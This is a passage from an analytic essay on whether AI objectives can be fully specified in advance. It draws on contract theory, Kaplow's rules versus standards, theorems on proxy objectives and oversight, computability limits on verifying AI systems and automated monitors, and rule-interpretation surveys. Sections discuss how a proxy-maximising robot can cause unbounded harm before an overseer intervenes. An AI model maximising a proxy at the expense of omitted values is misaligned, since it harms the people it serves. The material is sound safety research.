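| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

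If we know that feature 1 is 0, the state is 1, 4, 5 or 8, and half of these are in Z. If we also know that feature 2 is 0, only states 1 and 8 remain, and again half are in Z. Feature 3 separates the states in Z from the others among these eight states, but its values are reversed for the next eight, so it doesn't help over the whole list either. Each further feature follows the same pattern on a larger scale.

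In this construction, every state in Z has only finitely many 1s, and every state outside Z has only finitely many 0s. A finite clause cannot tell the two kinds of state apart because it checks only finitely many features. The short sentence "only finitely many features are 1" picks out Z exactly, but the model excludes it because it refers to infinitely many features at once, and nobody could apply it by checking features one by one. So "undescribable" here means only that no finite checklist picks out the event, even though a sentence may still describe it. In the general proof, something like a coin toss decides whether each state belongs to Z, and we should not expect such an event to have a short description of any kind.

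### The price of undescribability

Al-Najjar and colleagues need two unusual assumptions. The first is that very few of the conceivable states can occur. We can number the possible states in a list, although no list could contain every conceivable state, since these are all the endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The second is that the probability of a set of states is its frequency in the list, so the even-numbered states have probability one half and each single state has probability zero. This violates countable additivity, the usual rule that the probability of an endless list of mutually exclusive events, taken together, is the sum of their individual probabilities. The probabilities of the individual states add up to 0, although one of the states is certain to occur.

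Al-Najjar and colleagues also prove that any model with an event like Z must share these features. If probabilities are countably additive, any event built up from describable ones can be matched by a finite clause with as small a probability of error as desired, so Anderlini and Felli's kind of approximation is available again. And if an event like Z exists and every describable event has some probability, the possible states must be so sparse that an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses would have zero probability of being one of them. Al-Najjar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who rejects these features must give up the formal notion of an event that is undescribable because it is complex and not because the language is too poor.

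The reasons for leaving a cold resident where she is are not like Z. If we know that she is sitting with a dying friend, or that she walked there herself, it is much more likely that she should stay. *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2006) says that events which people understand well but find prohibitively difficult to describe beforehand "abound in real life". That is plausible, but most of them must be intermediate cases, which some describable facts help to predict. For such cases, the paper's mathematics supports a finite contract that uses the helpful facts and ignores the remaining variation. A designer should therefore write the rule about residents who have chosen where to sit, and expect it to be wrong sometimes.

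In both models, the parties know every relevant probability and consequence, and lack only a finite description. A designer who has never imagined a vigil also doesn't know how likely one is or what its consequences would be.

### Reporting what things are worth

The two people with the prize may not need to describe the event in advance. They could agree that whoever turns out to be better off will pay the other, which refers only to what the event is worth to them. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, generalized this idea in their irrelevance theorem. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, then under certain conditions they do just as well as they would if they could describe the physical states in advance. They write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

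The simplest case involves a seller, a buyer and a good that nobody can yet describe. The right good will be worth 100 to the buyer, and any other will be worth nothing. The contract lets the seller propose a good later, which the buyer can either accept for 90 or reject and pay nothing. The seller has an incentive to propose the right good because the buyer would gain nothing by accepting any other.

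It is harder when the value itself may vary and a court cannot observe it. In Maskin's example, the seller pays for research that determines how much the good will be worth to the buyer, and the buyer develops a component that lowers the seller's production cost. By the time of delivery, both of them know the value *v* and the cost *c*, but no court can check either number. The contract therefore relies on reports. The buyer announces a value v̂, the seller announces a cost ĉ, and the price is

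v̂ + ĉ + k,

where k is a constant they fixed at the start. Suppose the true value is 100, the true cost is 40 and k is −70. Honest reports lead to a price of 70, and each side gains 30, before counting what it spent earlier.

The buyer would like to report a lower value, because reporting 80 would cut the price to 50. To prevent this, the contract allows the seller to challenge the report. A challenged buyer first pays the seller a fine of 50, then chooses between two offers designed by the seller, either going without the good and paying nothing more or taking it for 90. A buyer who really valued the good at 80 would go without it, but one who values it at 100 will take it, which reveals that the report was false. If the buyer goes without the good, the challenge has failed and the seller must pay 100 to an outsider.

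| What happens | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Value is 100, buyer reports 100, no challenge | 30 | 30 |
| Value is 100, buyer reports 80, no challenge | 50 | 10 |
| Value is 100, buyer reports 80, seller challenges | −40 | 100 |
| Value is 80, buyer reports 80, seller challenges | −50 | −50 |

The seller gains by challenging a false report and loses by challenging a true one. The buyer expects this and reports truthfully, so no one pays a fine. A similar procedure with the roles reversed keeps the seller honest about the cost. Each extra unit of value raises the price by one unit, so the seller receives the full return on the research, even though no one could describe the good when they signed the contract.

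The 100 goes to an outsider because, if it went to the buyer, a buyer who had lied would go without the good to collect it. But this is a weak point, since just before the outsider is paid, both parties would be better off splitting the money between themselves. If the buyer could count on getting half, going without the good would leave the buyer with 0 instead of −40, so the false report would no longer come to light. Maskin replaces this fine with a gamble between the two parties. After a failed challenge, the seller either pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum from the buyer, with equal chances. A risk-averse seller will want to avoid the gamble, while the buyer gains nothing from it on average.

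Maskin and Tirole also describe cases in which the theorem fails. Suppose a worker's widgets come out blue if the worker has made an effort and red if not, and nobody cares about the colour for its own sake. The parties could have made payment depend on the colour if they had foreseen this, but if they did not, no later exchange of reports will reveal the colour, because it makes no difference to what anyone wants. The counterpart for a machine would be a sign of how it worked that does not affect the result, such as a log showing whether the care robot consulted the records before it acted. A designer who wants to base rewards on such a sign has to think of it in advance.

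### A designer and a machine as the parties

Under the irrelevance theorem, the parties report events afterwards instead of describing them in advance. The theorem depends on three assumptions that are hard for a designer and a machine to satisfy.

The parties must be able to foresee their possible payoffs and how likely each one is, even though they cannot foresee the events behind them. The designer might roughly estimate that on perhaps one night in a thousand it will matter a great deal that the robot leaves someone alone. Maskin doubts that even ordinary contracting parties can forecast payoffs as well as the theorem requires, and suggests that limited foresight may be the real reason contracts are incomplete. When he wrote, economists did not yet have a useful model of limited foresight.

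When the time comes, both parties must also know what each outcome is worth to each of them. The seller can expose the buyer's false report only because the seller knows the true value is 100. A robot that knew what every outcome was worth to the resident would not need the procedure, because it would already know how to apply the goal.

Finally, each party's choices must reveal what it values, and each party must want to avoid fines. If the designer offered the robot two options, the robot's choice would show which one scores higher on its own measure of comfort. The designer could learn something about the measure from this, but not whether the measure matches the resident's actual comfort.

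The simplest version of the contract, with the resident as the buyer, is more promising. The robot offers to take her back to bed, she says no, and it offers a blanket, which she accepts. Nobody had to describe a vigil in advance, and she needed only to know what she wanted. Her answer is a ruling made at the time, as step 4 requires. But she is not a supervisor, and the designer could have fixed the whole procedure before the robot left the factory. The procedure works only if the robot asks before it lifts her and she is a good judge of her own interests, which she was not when she had a fever and refused to leave the cold bath.

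### The cost of writing a rule

Even when a designer could describe a case in advance, doing so may not be worth the effort. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between deciding in advance and deciding later in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule gets its content before people act, as when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, gets most of its content afterwards, when a court decides what counted as excessive. Rules take more work to draft and standards take more work to apply, so the better choice depends on how often the question comes up.

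To put this in numbers, let a rule cost D_R to draft and J_R to apply to each case, and let a standard cost D_S and J_S. The rule becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds

(D_R − D_S) ÷ (J_S − J_R).

Suppose the care robot's designer and some experienced carers need 20 hours to write a detailed rule about residents who are out of bed at night, and 2 hours to write the standard "use good judgement, and ask the nurse". Each case takes 3 minutes of a nurse's time under the rule and 15 under the standard. The rule takes 18 hours longer to write but saves 12 minutes a case, so it makes up the extra time after 90 cases. If the robot works in 500 homes and each has one such case a week, that takes less than two days. A separate rule for vigils that took as long to write would need nine years to make up the extra time if there were ten vigils a year across all the homes.

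The calculation changes if the rule leads to more mistakes. Suppose that in one case in fifty it gives a wrong answer where a nurse would have been right, and that each of those mistakes is as bad as losing ten hours of a nurse's time. That is equivalent to losing an average of 12 minutes per case, which cancels the saving, so the effort of writing the rule is never recovered.

There is therefore an economic reason to leave some cases open even if they could be described in advance. Because software can apply one rule in thousands of places, it is worth its designers' while to write far more rules than a single nursing home would. Rare cases remain, and judging them as they arise takes less work than writing rules for them. Courts usually apply a standard after the event and award compensation, but a nurse has to judge before the robot moves the resident. A language model could also do the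 judging. If it applied the standard well, each case would take much less work to judge, so fewer rules would be worth writing. A judgement can also serve as a rule for later cases, as Kaplow observed of courts that follow precedent. If the nurse's ruling on one vigil is added to the robot's instructions, the next home may not need a new ruling, provided that the robot can recognise a similar case.

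### Terms that nobody wrote down

People still sign incomplete contracts, mostly without elaborate procedures for announcing and challenging values. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, they can do this because courts, customs and shared expectations supply the missing terms. Their example compares the robot that knocks over a vase while moving boxes across a room with a person hired on the same terms. The person is also paid for each box, with no mention of vases, but would walk around the vase. The contract has an implied term against breaking it, because anyone who did so might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

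The authors argue that designers leave things out of a machine's reward for much the same reasons that people leave them out of contracts, and that these omissions are largely unavoidable. They add that more detail is not always better, drawing on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, the care robot's designer can measure skin temperature more easily than the value of company, so a smaller reward for warmth might work better.

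Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines that can predict how the community around them would judge an action, and that treat expected condemnation as a reason not to act, much as guilt and shame deter people. They consider writing all of a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether it is acceptable to break the vase depends on too many things. The boxes may contain medical equipment for badly injured patients, and then nobody will care about a vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely.

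This would probably be enough for the vigil. Few communities would approve of a carer who wheeled a woman away from her dying friend to keep her warm, and a robot that could predict their reaction would leave her there. But the proposal is a conjecture, supported by an analogy with human workers. A worker who ignores an implied term risks losing wages and reputation, while a machine faces only whatever penalty its designer managed to build in.

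A designer who relies on norms also gives up some control over interpretation, because the robot will follow the community's reading even where the designer's differs. Norms do not decide every case, either. No one would condemn a nurse for coaxing the resident into bed at three in the morning, or for letting her stay where she is. People can take hard cases to court, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions to resolve such ambiguities.

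*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2025) applies the analogy to language models. It treats the developer or user as the employer, the model as the employee, and an action together with its reward as the contract. The analogy is loose in places. For example, the paper says that the model "rejects" the contract if it does not converge on the desired output, but this is a failure of training, not a refusal. Still, the paper's examples show why a community's norms are hard to specify in advance. A model that suggests an evening in a bar may violate local custom, and one trained mainly on texts from before the Covid pandemic may still treat working from home as unprofessional. The paper also reports that existing models mostly reflect Western values.

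To fill the gaps, they recommend teaching models more of these contextual norms, finding fair ways to combine the preferences of different groups, and using written principles, which can guide a model without a person ruling on each case. They also set out an alternative view, which criticises the contract analogy for treating an incomplete objective as the designer's lack of information, when the more important question may be the political one of who should decide what the model aims at. On this view, the gaps are an opportunity for the people who live with a system to help shape it. In the nursing home, that would mean asking the residents and their families how they want the robot to treat someone sitting up with a dying friend, and asking again as their views change.

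## Theorems about machine objectives

A contract for moving boxes can leave out the vase because the person who signs it will walk around the vase anyway. A machine that maximises a written objective has no reason to protect what the objective omits. Some researchers have tried to prove how much damage an omission can do. Others have tried to prove the separate claims that every specification must omit something, or that nobody can verify whether a machine follows its specification. Several of the theorems take step 3 of the argument about goals as a premise, and others assume that a complete specification exists.

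### Leaving a feature out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives the first formal result of this kind. In its model, a person values L features of the world and would always like more of each. A constraint limits how much of them the world can contain at once, so more of one eventually means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy objective, a measurable goal that counts only J of the L features, with J smaller than L. The robot increases this objective as far as the constraint allows.

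Suppose the care robot divides a resident's 16 waking hours among rest, exercise, company and things she chooses for herself. The true value of a day is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each, so each extra hour of one thing adds less than the hour before. The best possible day has four hours of each, with a value of 4 × √4 = 8. The robot's proxy objective adds up only the square roots for rest and exercise, so it is highest when each gets eight hours and the other two get none. The true value of that day is 2 × √8, or about 5.66.

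The robot may do some good at first. In the table, the resident starts with plenty of company and too little rest, and her days improve before they get worse. The last column shows the results if the true value is instead the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours.

| Rest, exercise, company, own choice (hours) | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6, 6 | 7.73 | 4.97 |
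| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8.00 | 5.55 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 7.29 | 3.89 |
| 8, 8, 0, 0 | 5.66 | no lower limit |

With logarithms, the loss has no limit. The value is about −4.0 if the robot leaves the resident one minute a day for company and one for her own choices, and about −12.2 if it leaves her one second for each.

The general theorem gives two conditions under which a loss is unlimited in this way. First, for any level of value, the possible states of the world worth at least that much must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, any fixed proxy objective that omits a feature will eventually take the true value below any level we name. Lowering an omitted feature leaves the robot more room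 to raise one that the proxy counts, so the proxy keeps rising until the omitted features are as low as they can go. The first condition ensures that no possible gain elsewhere can make up for this. The example with logarithms satisfies both conditions if we measure each feature by the logarithm of its hours, which can fall without limit. With square roots, no feature can fall below zero, so the damage stops at 5.66.

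Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two of the four features the proxy objective counted.

The theorem doesn't support step 3, because one of the model's assumptions is that the designer cannot mention every feature. It supports a restricted form of step 4: if a machine maximises a fixed objective that omits something the designer values, and nobody intervenes, the designer's intention will not prevail. A human nurse does not maximise anything so relentlessly, and a designer could build a robot that stops adjusting the resident's day once the day is good enough.

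### Holding still or checking in

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can make the robot useful. One is to require the robot to hold every unmentioned feature steady. Suppose the resident's day begins with one hour of rest, three of exercise and six each of company and her own choices. The robot may now redistribute only the four hours of rest and exercise. Splitting them evenly raises the true value from 7.63 to 7.73, and any gain in the proxy objective is also a gain in true value. But the robot can never reach 8, because that would mean trading some company for rest. It must also hold steady a large set of features that nobody has listed for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard. This remedy is a form of upfront specification and needs no supervisor.

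The other remedy is oversight, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the proxy objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. Oversight alone doesn't guarantee a benefit, because before the first check the robot could destroy a great deal of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the robot off immediately, which produces no benefit.

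Oversight works better if the robot is efficient, taking from omitted features only what it needs to improve the ones it counts, and if it changes the world only a little between checks. The person can then tell it to pursue whichever features currently gain most from extra resources. On the first day in the table, more rest or exercise adds value at a rate of about 0.35 an hour, and more company at about 0.20, so rest and exercise are the right features to count. When all four features reach four hours, the person should stop the robot. If the person checks late, when rest and exercise are at five hours each and company and the resident's own choices are at three, the person can switch the objective to the latter two. Combining this kind of oversight with the first remedy brings the world to its best possible state.

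Within the model, then, oversight can succeed where a fixed objective fails. But the overseer in the model sees the whole state of the world and knows how much every feature matters, including the features missing from the proxy. The overseer is only limited by being unable to put all of them into the robot's objective at once. The care robot's designer, however, was limited by not having thought of the vigil, and a night nurse who doesn't know about the dying friend is limited in a similar way.

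### Naming every feature

Sven Neth has objected that the 2020 model covers only proxies that leave features out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies proxies that count everything the designer values but may weigh it differently. A state is efficient if increasing any feature requires reducing another. If the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind will drive the true value to a given level or below exactly when at least one efficient state is worth no more than that level. The proof starts from such a state and constructs a proxy that rises with every feature and has its maximum there.

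Even when the robot counts all four features, a slight difference in how it weights them can lead it to plan the resident's day badly. Suppose it adds up the hours but values an hour of rest very slightly more than an hour of anything else. It will assign all 16 hours to rest. The true value of that day is √16 = 4, which is lower than when the robot ignored two features.

Cross and colleagues also consider a machine that has learned its values and passed a demanding test. The test requires its values to match the designer's within a chosen tolerance, except in a chosen fraction of sampled situations. They prove that, however small the tolerance and the fraction, some set of values would pass and still be disastrous to maximise. Roughly, they take the designer's values and add a thin spike at the worst possible state. The resulting values match the designer's almost everywhere but rank that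 state highest.

These results show that harmful objectives can pass such tests. They don't show that training is likely to produce such objectives, and Cross and colleagues call the spiked example unnatural. The results therefore support step 4 if control means a guarantee, but leave open how often a trained robot would misread its goal. As a remedy, Cross and colleagues suggest a quantilizer, a machine that chooses an action from the best few per cent instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This, too, is something a designer would build in beforehand.

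### Information about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, tries to prove something close to step 3 itself. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in a machine's specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are whether a situation is harmful. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

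I(O;I) < H(O)

whenever harm is external to the specification, so some uncertainty always remains. Standard information theory gives only I(O;I) ≤ H(O), with equality when the specification settles every case. To rule out equality, Young argues that O is external and so contains information that is not in I, whereas a perfect specification would determine O completely.

The problem is that "external" is ambiguous. It could mean that the facts about harm do not depend on what the specification says, which is true of most facts but does not imply that the specification misses any of them. It could also mean that the specification lacks some of the information about harm, but then the theorem assumes its conclusion.

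A small example shows that the first meaning isn't enough. A ward has two patients, and only the one in bed A is allergic to penicillin. A robot is about to give penicillin to one of them, each equally likely, and the only possible harm is an allergic reaction. Whether the dose will do harm depends on the patient's immune system, not on anything the designer wrote. The two answers are equally likely, so H(O) is one bit. The designer then adds the rule "never give penicillin to the patient in bed A". This finite rule classifies both cases correctly, so it captures the external fact exactly and I(O;I) is also one bit.

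Harm in general is harder to define than an allergic reaction. Young measures a concept's ambiguity by how much people's interpretations of it vary, and gives the example of choosing between one severely injured patient and five with moderate injuries. If people disagree about which choice does less harm, no specification can match them all, but neither can a supervisor's ruling. Young also argues, in a passage labelled a conjecture, that a specification must fall short whenever this ambiguity is above zero. Young infers from H(O) being positive that I(O;I) is smaller than H(O), and the penicillin case is a counterexample to that inference as well. The theorem therefore gives no independent support to either step. Yao (2025) similarly assumes, in *The Alignment Trap*, that examples can teach a machine a safety rule only if somebody already knows how the rule applies in every context.

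### When outcomes follow no pattern

A more careful argument from information theory appears in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much a designer must communicate about what is valuable before a very capable machine can safely maximise the resulting objective. The objective scores only outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the machine learns how its environment works. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least

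(1 ÷ p) × D.

Here p is the machine's highest average probability of bringing about any particular outcome it aimed at. D is larger when safety requires a much better result than the machine would get by maximising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. The factor 1 ÷ p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, and so must convey enough for the machine to find another good outcome if the first is out of reach, and another if that one is too.

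How large the bound is depends heavily on these numbers. Suppose p is one in a million, safety requires an average value of 0.5, and the figure for an unrelated objective is 0.01. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.33,

and the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is less than many photographs take up, though it is only a minimum. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a machine that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

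The proof also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so the machine can't use what it learns about one to predict another. An extended version lets the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. The independence assumption is close to the premise that step 3 lacked, that the exceptions to a goal follow no pattern. It is also similar to the assumption in contract theory that some events can't be predicted with the help of any finite clause. But people's values do follow patterns. Somebody who knows that a resident should be allowed to stay with a dying friend can infer a good deal about what should happen when a sister is dying, or when a friend is waiting for bad news. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but doubt that generalisation would make the task manageable.

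Their paper also considers options besides oversight. They prove that limiting a machine's capability by the right amount can make even a poorly specified objective useful. They suggest letting the machine keep learning what people want while it works, but leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future research.

If values do follow a pattern, a designer can test whether a machine has learned it. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose replacing a single objective with many specific requirements, each with its own measure of failure, range of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to imitate people's ordinary driving and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. Once the car meets the first, driving even more like a person on an empty road cannot make up for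 failing the second. The designer trains the machine on some requirements and tests it on others it has never encountered.

By the theorem, a designer can estimate how much worse the machine does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones used in training. Drawing 3,506 fresh requirements, testing ten examples of each, and doing the same amount of testing on the training requirements is enough to estimate this gap to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. The total is 70,120 examples, however complicated the machine is, because the proof uses only the fact that averages of independent samples vary less as the samples grow.

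If control means reliability, this counts against step 4, because it lets a designer gather evidence, before the machine is in use, that it will handle requirements it wasn't trained on. However, the evidence concerns only average performance on requirements drawn from the same source as those in the test. If no one involved would have written a requirement about sitting with the dying, a good score is little evidence that the machine will handle the vigil well. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want.

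### Verifying an arbitrary program

Theorems from computability theory concern a different problem, which is whether anyone can verify that a machine will do what its designer has already specified exactly. The central result is Rice's theorem of 1953. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property.

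The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we had a perfect test of whether a robot's controller will ever open the medicine cabinet. For any program, we could write a controller that runs it internally and opens the cabinet if and only if the program stops. The controller would be safe exactly when the program runs for ever, so testing the controller would tell us whether the program stops. No procedure can do this for every program, so a perfect safety test is impossible.

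Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply this theorem to AI. They assume the designer has a judge function, a program that determines for every input and output whether the output is acceptable. Under this assumption, step 3 is false, because the judge function is a complete specification of finite length. Still, no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy that specification.

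They still allow for a system that provably satisfies it. If designers start with components that have the property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, they can build an unlimited number of such systems. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so if its input is L bits long, we could in principle check all 2^L inputs, although at 300 bits there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. A method that takes less computation is to run the judge function on each output and substitute a harmless default whenever the output fails. The guarantee may disappear if an agent runs the network repeatedly in a loop that might never end, but a fixed limit on the number of steps restores it. For the care robot, all of this depends on having a judge function that evaluates the vigil correctly.

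*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) considers rulebooks of finite length that approve a program only if there is finite written evidence of safety that a machine can check. If the rule is that a program must never perform a certain forbidden action, every such rulebook fails to approve some program that obeys the rule or approves some program that breaks it. The rule itself is short and perfectly clear, so the theorem is about certifying obedience and does not support step 3.

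### One system and its overseer

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but it doesn't make any particular program unverifiable. A two-line program that turns on a lamp, for example, will clearly never open a medicine cabinet. Developers can choose to deploy a system whose structure lets them prove what they need to know. The proof may be too long or too difficult to find in practice, especially for a large neural network, but that difficulty doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

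Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues that verifying one finite system is not enough if the system can rewrite itself. A lasting guarantee would have to cover whatever it becomes, and no procedure can provide that for every self-modifying system. But the paper accepts that one fixed system can be verified at one moment. A care robot whose program stays the same between inspections is closer to that case.

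The same limits apply to algorithmic overseers, so no automated monitor can work perfectly on arbitrary programs. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a supervisor capable of auditing a fully general machine would itself be such a machine, and would need its own supervisor. Given Rice's theorem, then, we have no reason to expect automated oversight to provide a guarantee that upfront specification could not. No one has shown that people can solve problems of this kind that no algorithm can solve.

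Overseers often have an easier task, since they can stop a machine when they see what it is about to do, without predicting everything it might ever do. A night nurse, for example, can see the robot reaching for a resident's arm. But a lock on the medicine cabinet also blocks each forbidden attempt as it happens, and the designer can install it at the factory. Either way, somebody must already have decided which actions to block. Neither the nurse nor the designer of an automatic brake can use computability theory to determine that moving the resident tonight would be a mistake.

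### Checking one's own reading

A machine might instead check for itself that it has understood its instructions. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) models this check. Each ambiguous word in a set of instructions has two possible meanings, and constraints limit which meanings can go together. The machine must determine whether some choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

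One example uses three principles. "Be helpful" may mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" may mean not stating falsehoods or correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" may mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Two constraints limit how these meanings can be combined. A machine that gives users what they request needs a record of the conversation, so it cannot also follow the rule against recording. A machine that corrects misconceptions must be serving users' best interests, because they may not have asked for corrections. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

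If each of n words has two possible meanings, there are 2ⁿ combinations of meanings. Young proves that deciding whether any combination satisfies all the constraints is NP-complete, by translating a standard problem called 3-SAT into this one. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical conditions. Each true-or-false variable becomes a word with two meanings, and each condition becomes a constraint. A machine can quickly check a proposed combination, but no known algorithm quickly finds one that satisfies the constraints in every case where one exists.

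Young infers that a system that responds quickly to a complex instruction cannot have verified its interpretation completely, but this is too strong as a general rule because the result concerns the hardest cases. Twenty words with two possible meanings each allow about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly, and many larger problems have a structure that makes them easy to solve. An outside checker with the same words and constraints would have to solve the same problem, so the difficulty does not come from the machine examining itself.

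Even a complete check would establish only that the instructions can be read consistently. In the example, five readings would remain, and the check would not show which one the designer meant. Someone who knew could specify it without searching through the combinations, either before the machine went into use or when the question came up.

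## Experiments: people and language models applying general instructions

When an instruction leaves a case open, the person or machine applying it may still decide the case as the instruction's author would. According to step 4 of the argument, a designer can't count on this unless someone rules on the case when it arises. Researchers can test that claim by giving many people or machines the same short instruction and comparing what they do.

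### A rule against vehicles

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart thought such a rule had a core of settled meaning. It plainly covers cars, and people can see that without thinking about morality, even if they disagree about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied with the example of a working truck from the Second World War that some local patriots want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but it endangers nobody. Fuller concluded that we cannot tell what a rule covers, even in apparently easy cases, without considering its purpose.

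Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually apply rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested this in four surveys. In the first, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one of them ran around barking. They also read that the purpose of the ban was to stop customers being disturbed. Each volunteer then judged four of these eight cases:

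| What the customer brings | Share who say it breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| A badly behaved dog in a pig costume | 98% |
| A badly behaved dog | 96% |
| A quiet dog that could pass for a toy | 90% |
| A guide dog | 48% |
| A stuffed dog | 44% |
| A robot dog | 27% |
| A cat | 23% |
| A goldfish | 7% |

Nearly all the volunteers agreed about the noisy dogs and the goldfish, but they split almost evenly over the guide dog, even though they had all read the same rule and the same purpose. Stating a rule's purpose therefore does not bring readers to a single interpretation, at least if the author doesn't also tell them how much weight to give the purpose.

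In the second survey, 200 volunteers judged four rules, including one against shoes in the house and one against vehicles in the park. The researchers varied whether an action went against the wording of the rule, its purpose, both or neither. Someone who tries on brand-new shoes indoors breaks the wording of the shoe rule without dirtying the floor, while someone who walks in with muddy bare feet dirties the floor without breaking the wording. Volunteers found a violation in 62 per cent of cases that went against only the wording, 22 per cent that went against only the purpose, 93 per cent that went against both and 4 per cent that went against neither. Wording counted for more than purpose, as Hart might have expected, but neither alone determined the judgments. The exception was Hart's own park rule, where the researchers had used a toy car as the harmless vehicle and most people apparently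 did not regard it as a vehicle.

The third survey used 24 borderline cases, such as a driver who dictates a text message by voice where the law forbids sending text messages while driving. Some of the 175 volunteers judged whether each person had broken the rule, others whether the person had done what its wording described, and others whether the person was morally to blame. This time, judgements about whether the rule was broken correlated about as strongly with judgements of blame (0.61) as with judgements about the wording (0.55).

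The fourth survey, of 364 people, helps explain the difference. Volunteers rated how far they agreed that somebody had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. When they weren't asked about blame, harmless acts that broke the rule's wording averaged 3.46 and harmful acts that complied with it averaged 3.54, which is nearly the same. When they also had to say whether the person was morally to blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that people who can express their moral verdict separately are more inclined to go by the wording when judging whether a rule was broken.

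This complicates the idea that a machine should read a goal as its designer would, because the designer's reading may depend on the question asked. The care robot's designer might say that wheeling the resident back to bed complied with the instruction to keep her comfortable, since she was cold and her back hurt, but would say no if asked whether it was the right thing to do. A machine trained on judgments of compliance would therefore learn something different from one trained on judgments of what was right.

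The surveys asked only about rule-breaking, and a person can consistently think that a guide dog breaks the rule and let it in anyway. The volunteers also came from social media, and many had legal training. A later study, *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen and colleagues, 2022), found in 15 countries that people generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though how much more varied markedly between countries. Legal experts were more inclined than other people to set their moral views aside. In a two-player game without communication, rewarding matching answers made people rely more on the wording.

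The players' behaviour makes sense because the wording is the information they share. A designer and a robot that cannot confer are in a similar position. A designer who mainly wants to predict what the robot will do therefore has a reason to build one that reads instructions literally. But a robot that reads the comfort goal literally sends the resident back to bed.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

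Four American academics, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, tested whether programmers would agree on how to enforce a speed limit. Like an instruction to hold a room at 21 degrees, a speed limit seems to need hardly any interpretation, since a car is either above the limit or it isn't. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes how the academics gave 52 programmers the same data from a sensor in a car on an hour-long commute, and had each write a program to find violations and issue tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

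Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second, and the driver does 58 miles an hour for five minutes where the limit is 55. A program that treats every reading as an offence issues 300 tickets. A program that treats the whole five minutes as one offence issues a single ticket, and one that allows a tolerance of five miles an hour issues none. All three use the same limit and measure the speed correctly. The people who wrote speeding laws did not have to choose between these interpretations, because a police officer with a speed gun cannot follow one car continuously. Officers also overlook small excesses. One reason to do so appears in the data, where the car went above the limit on hills even with the cruise control set to it.

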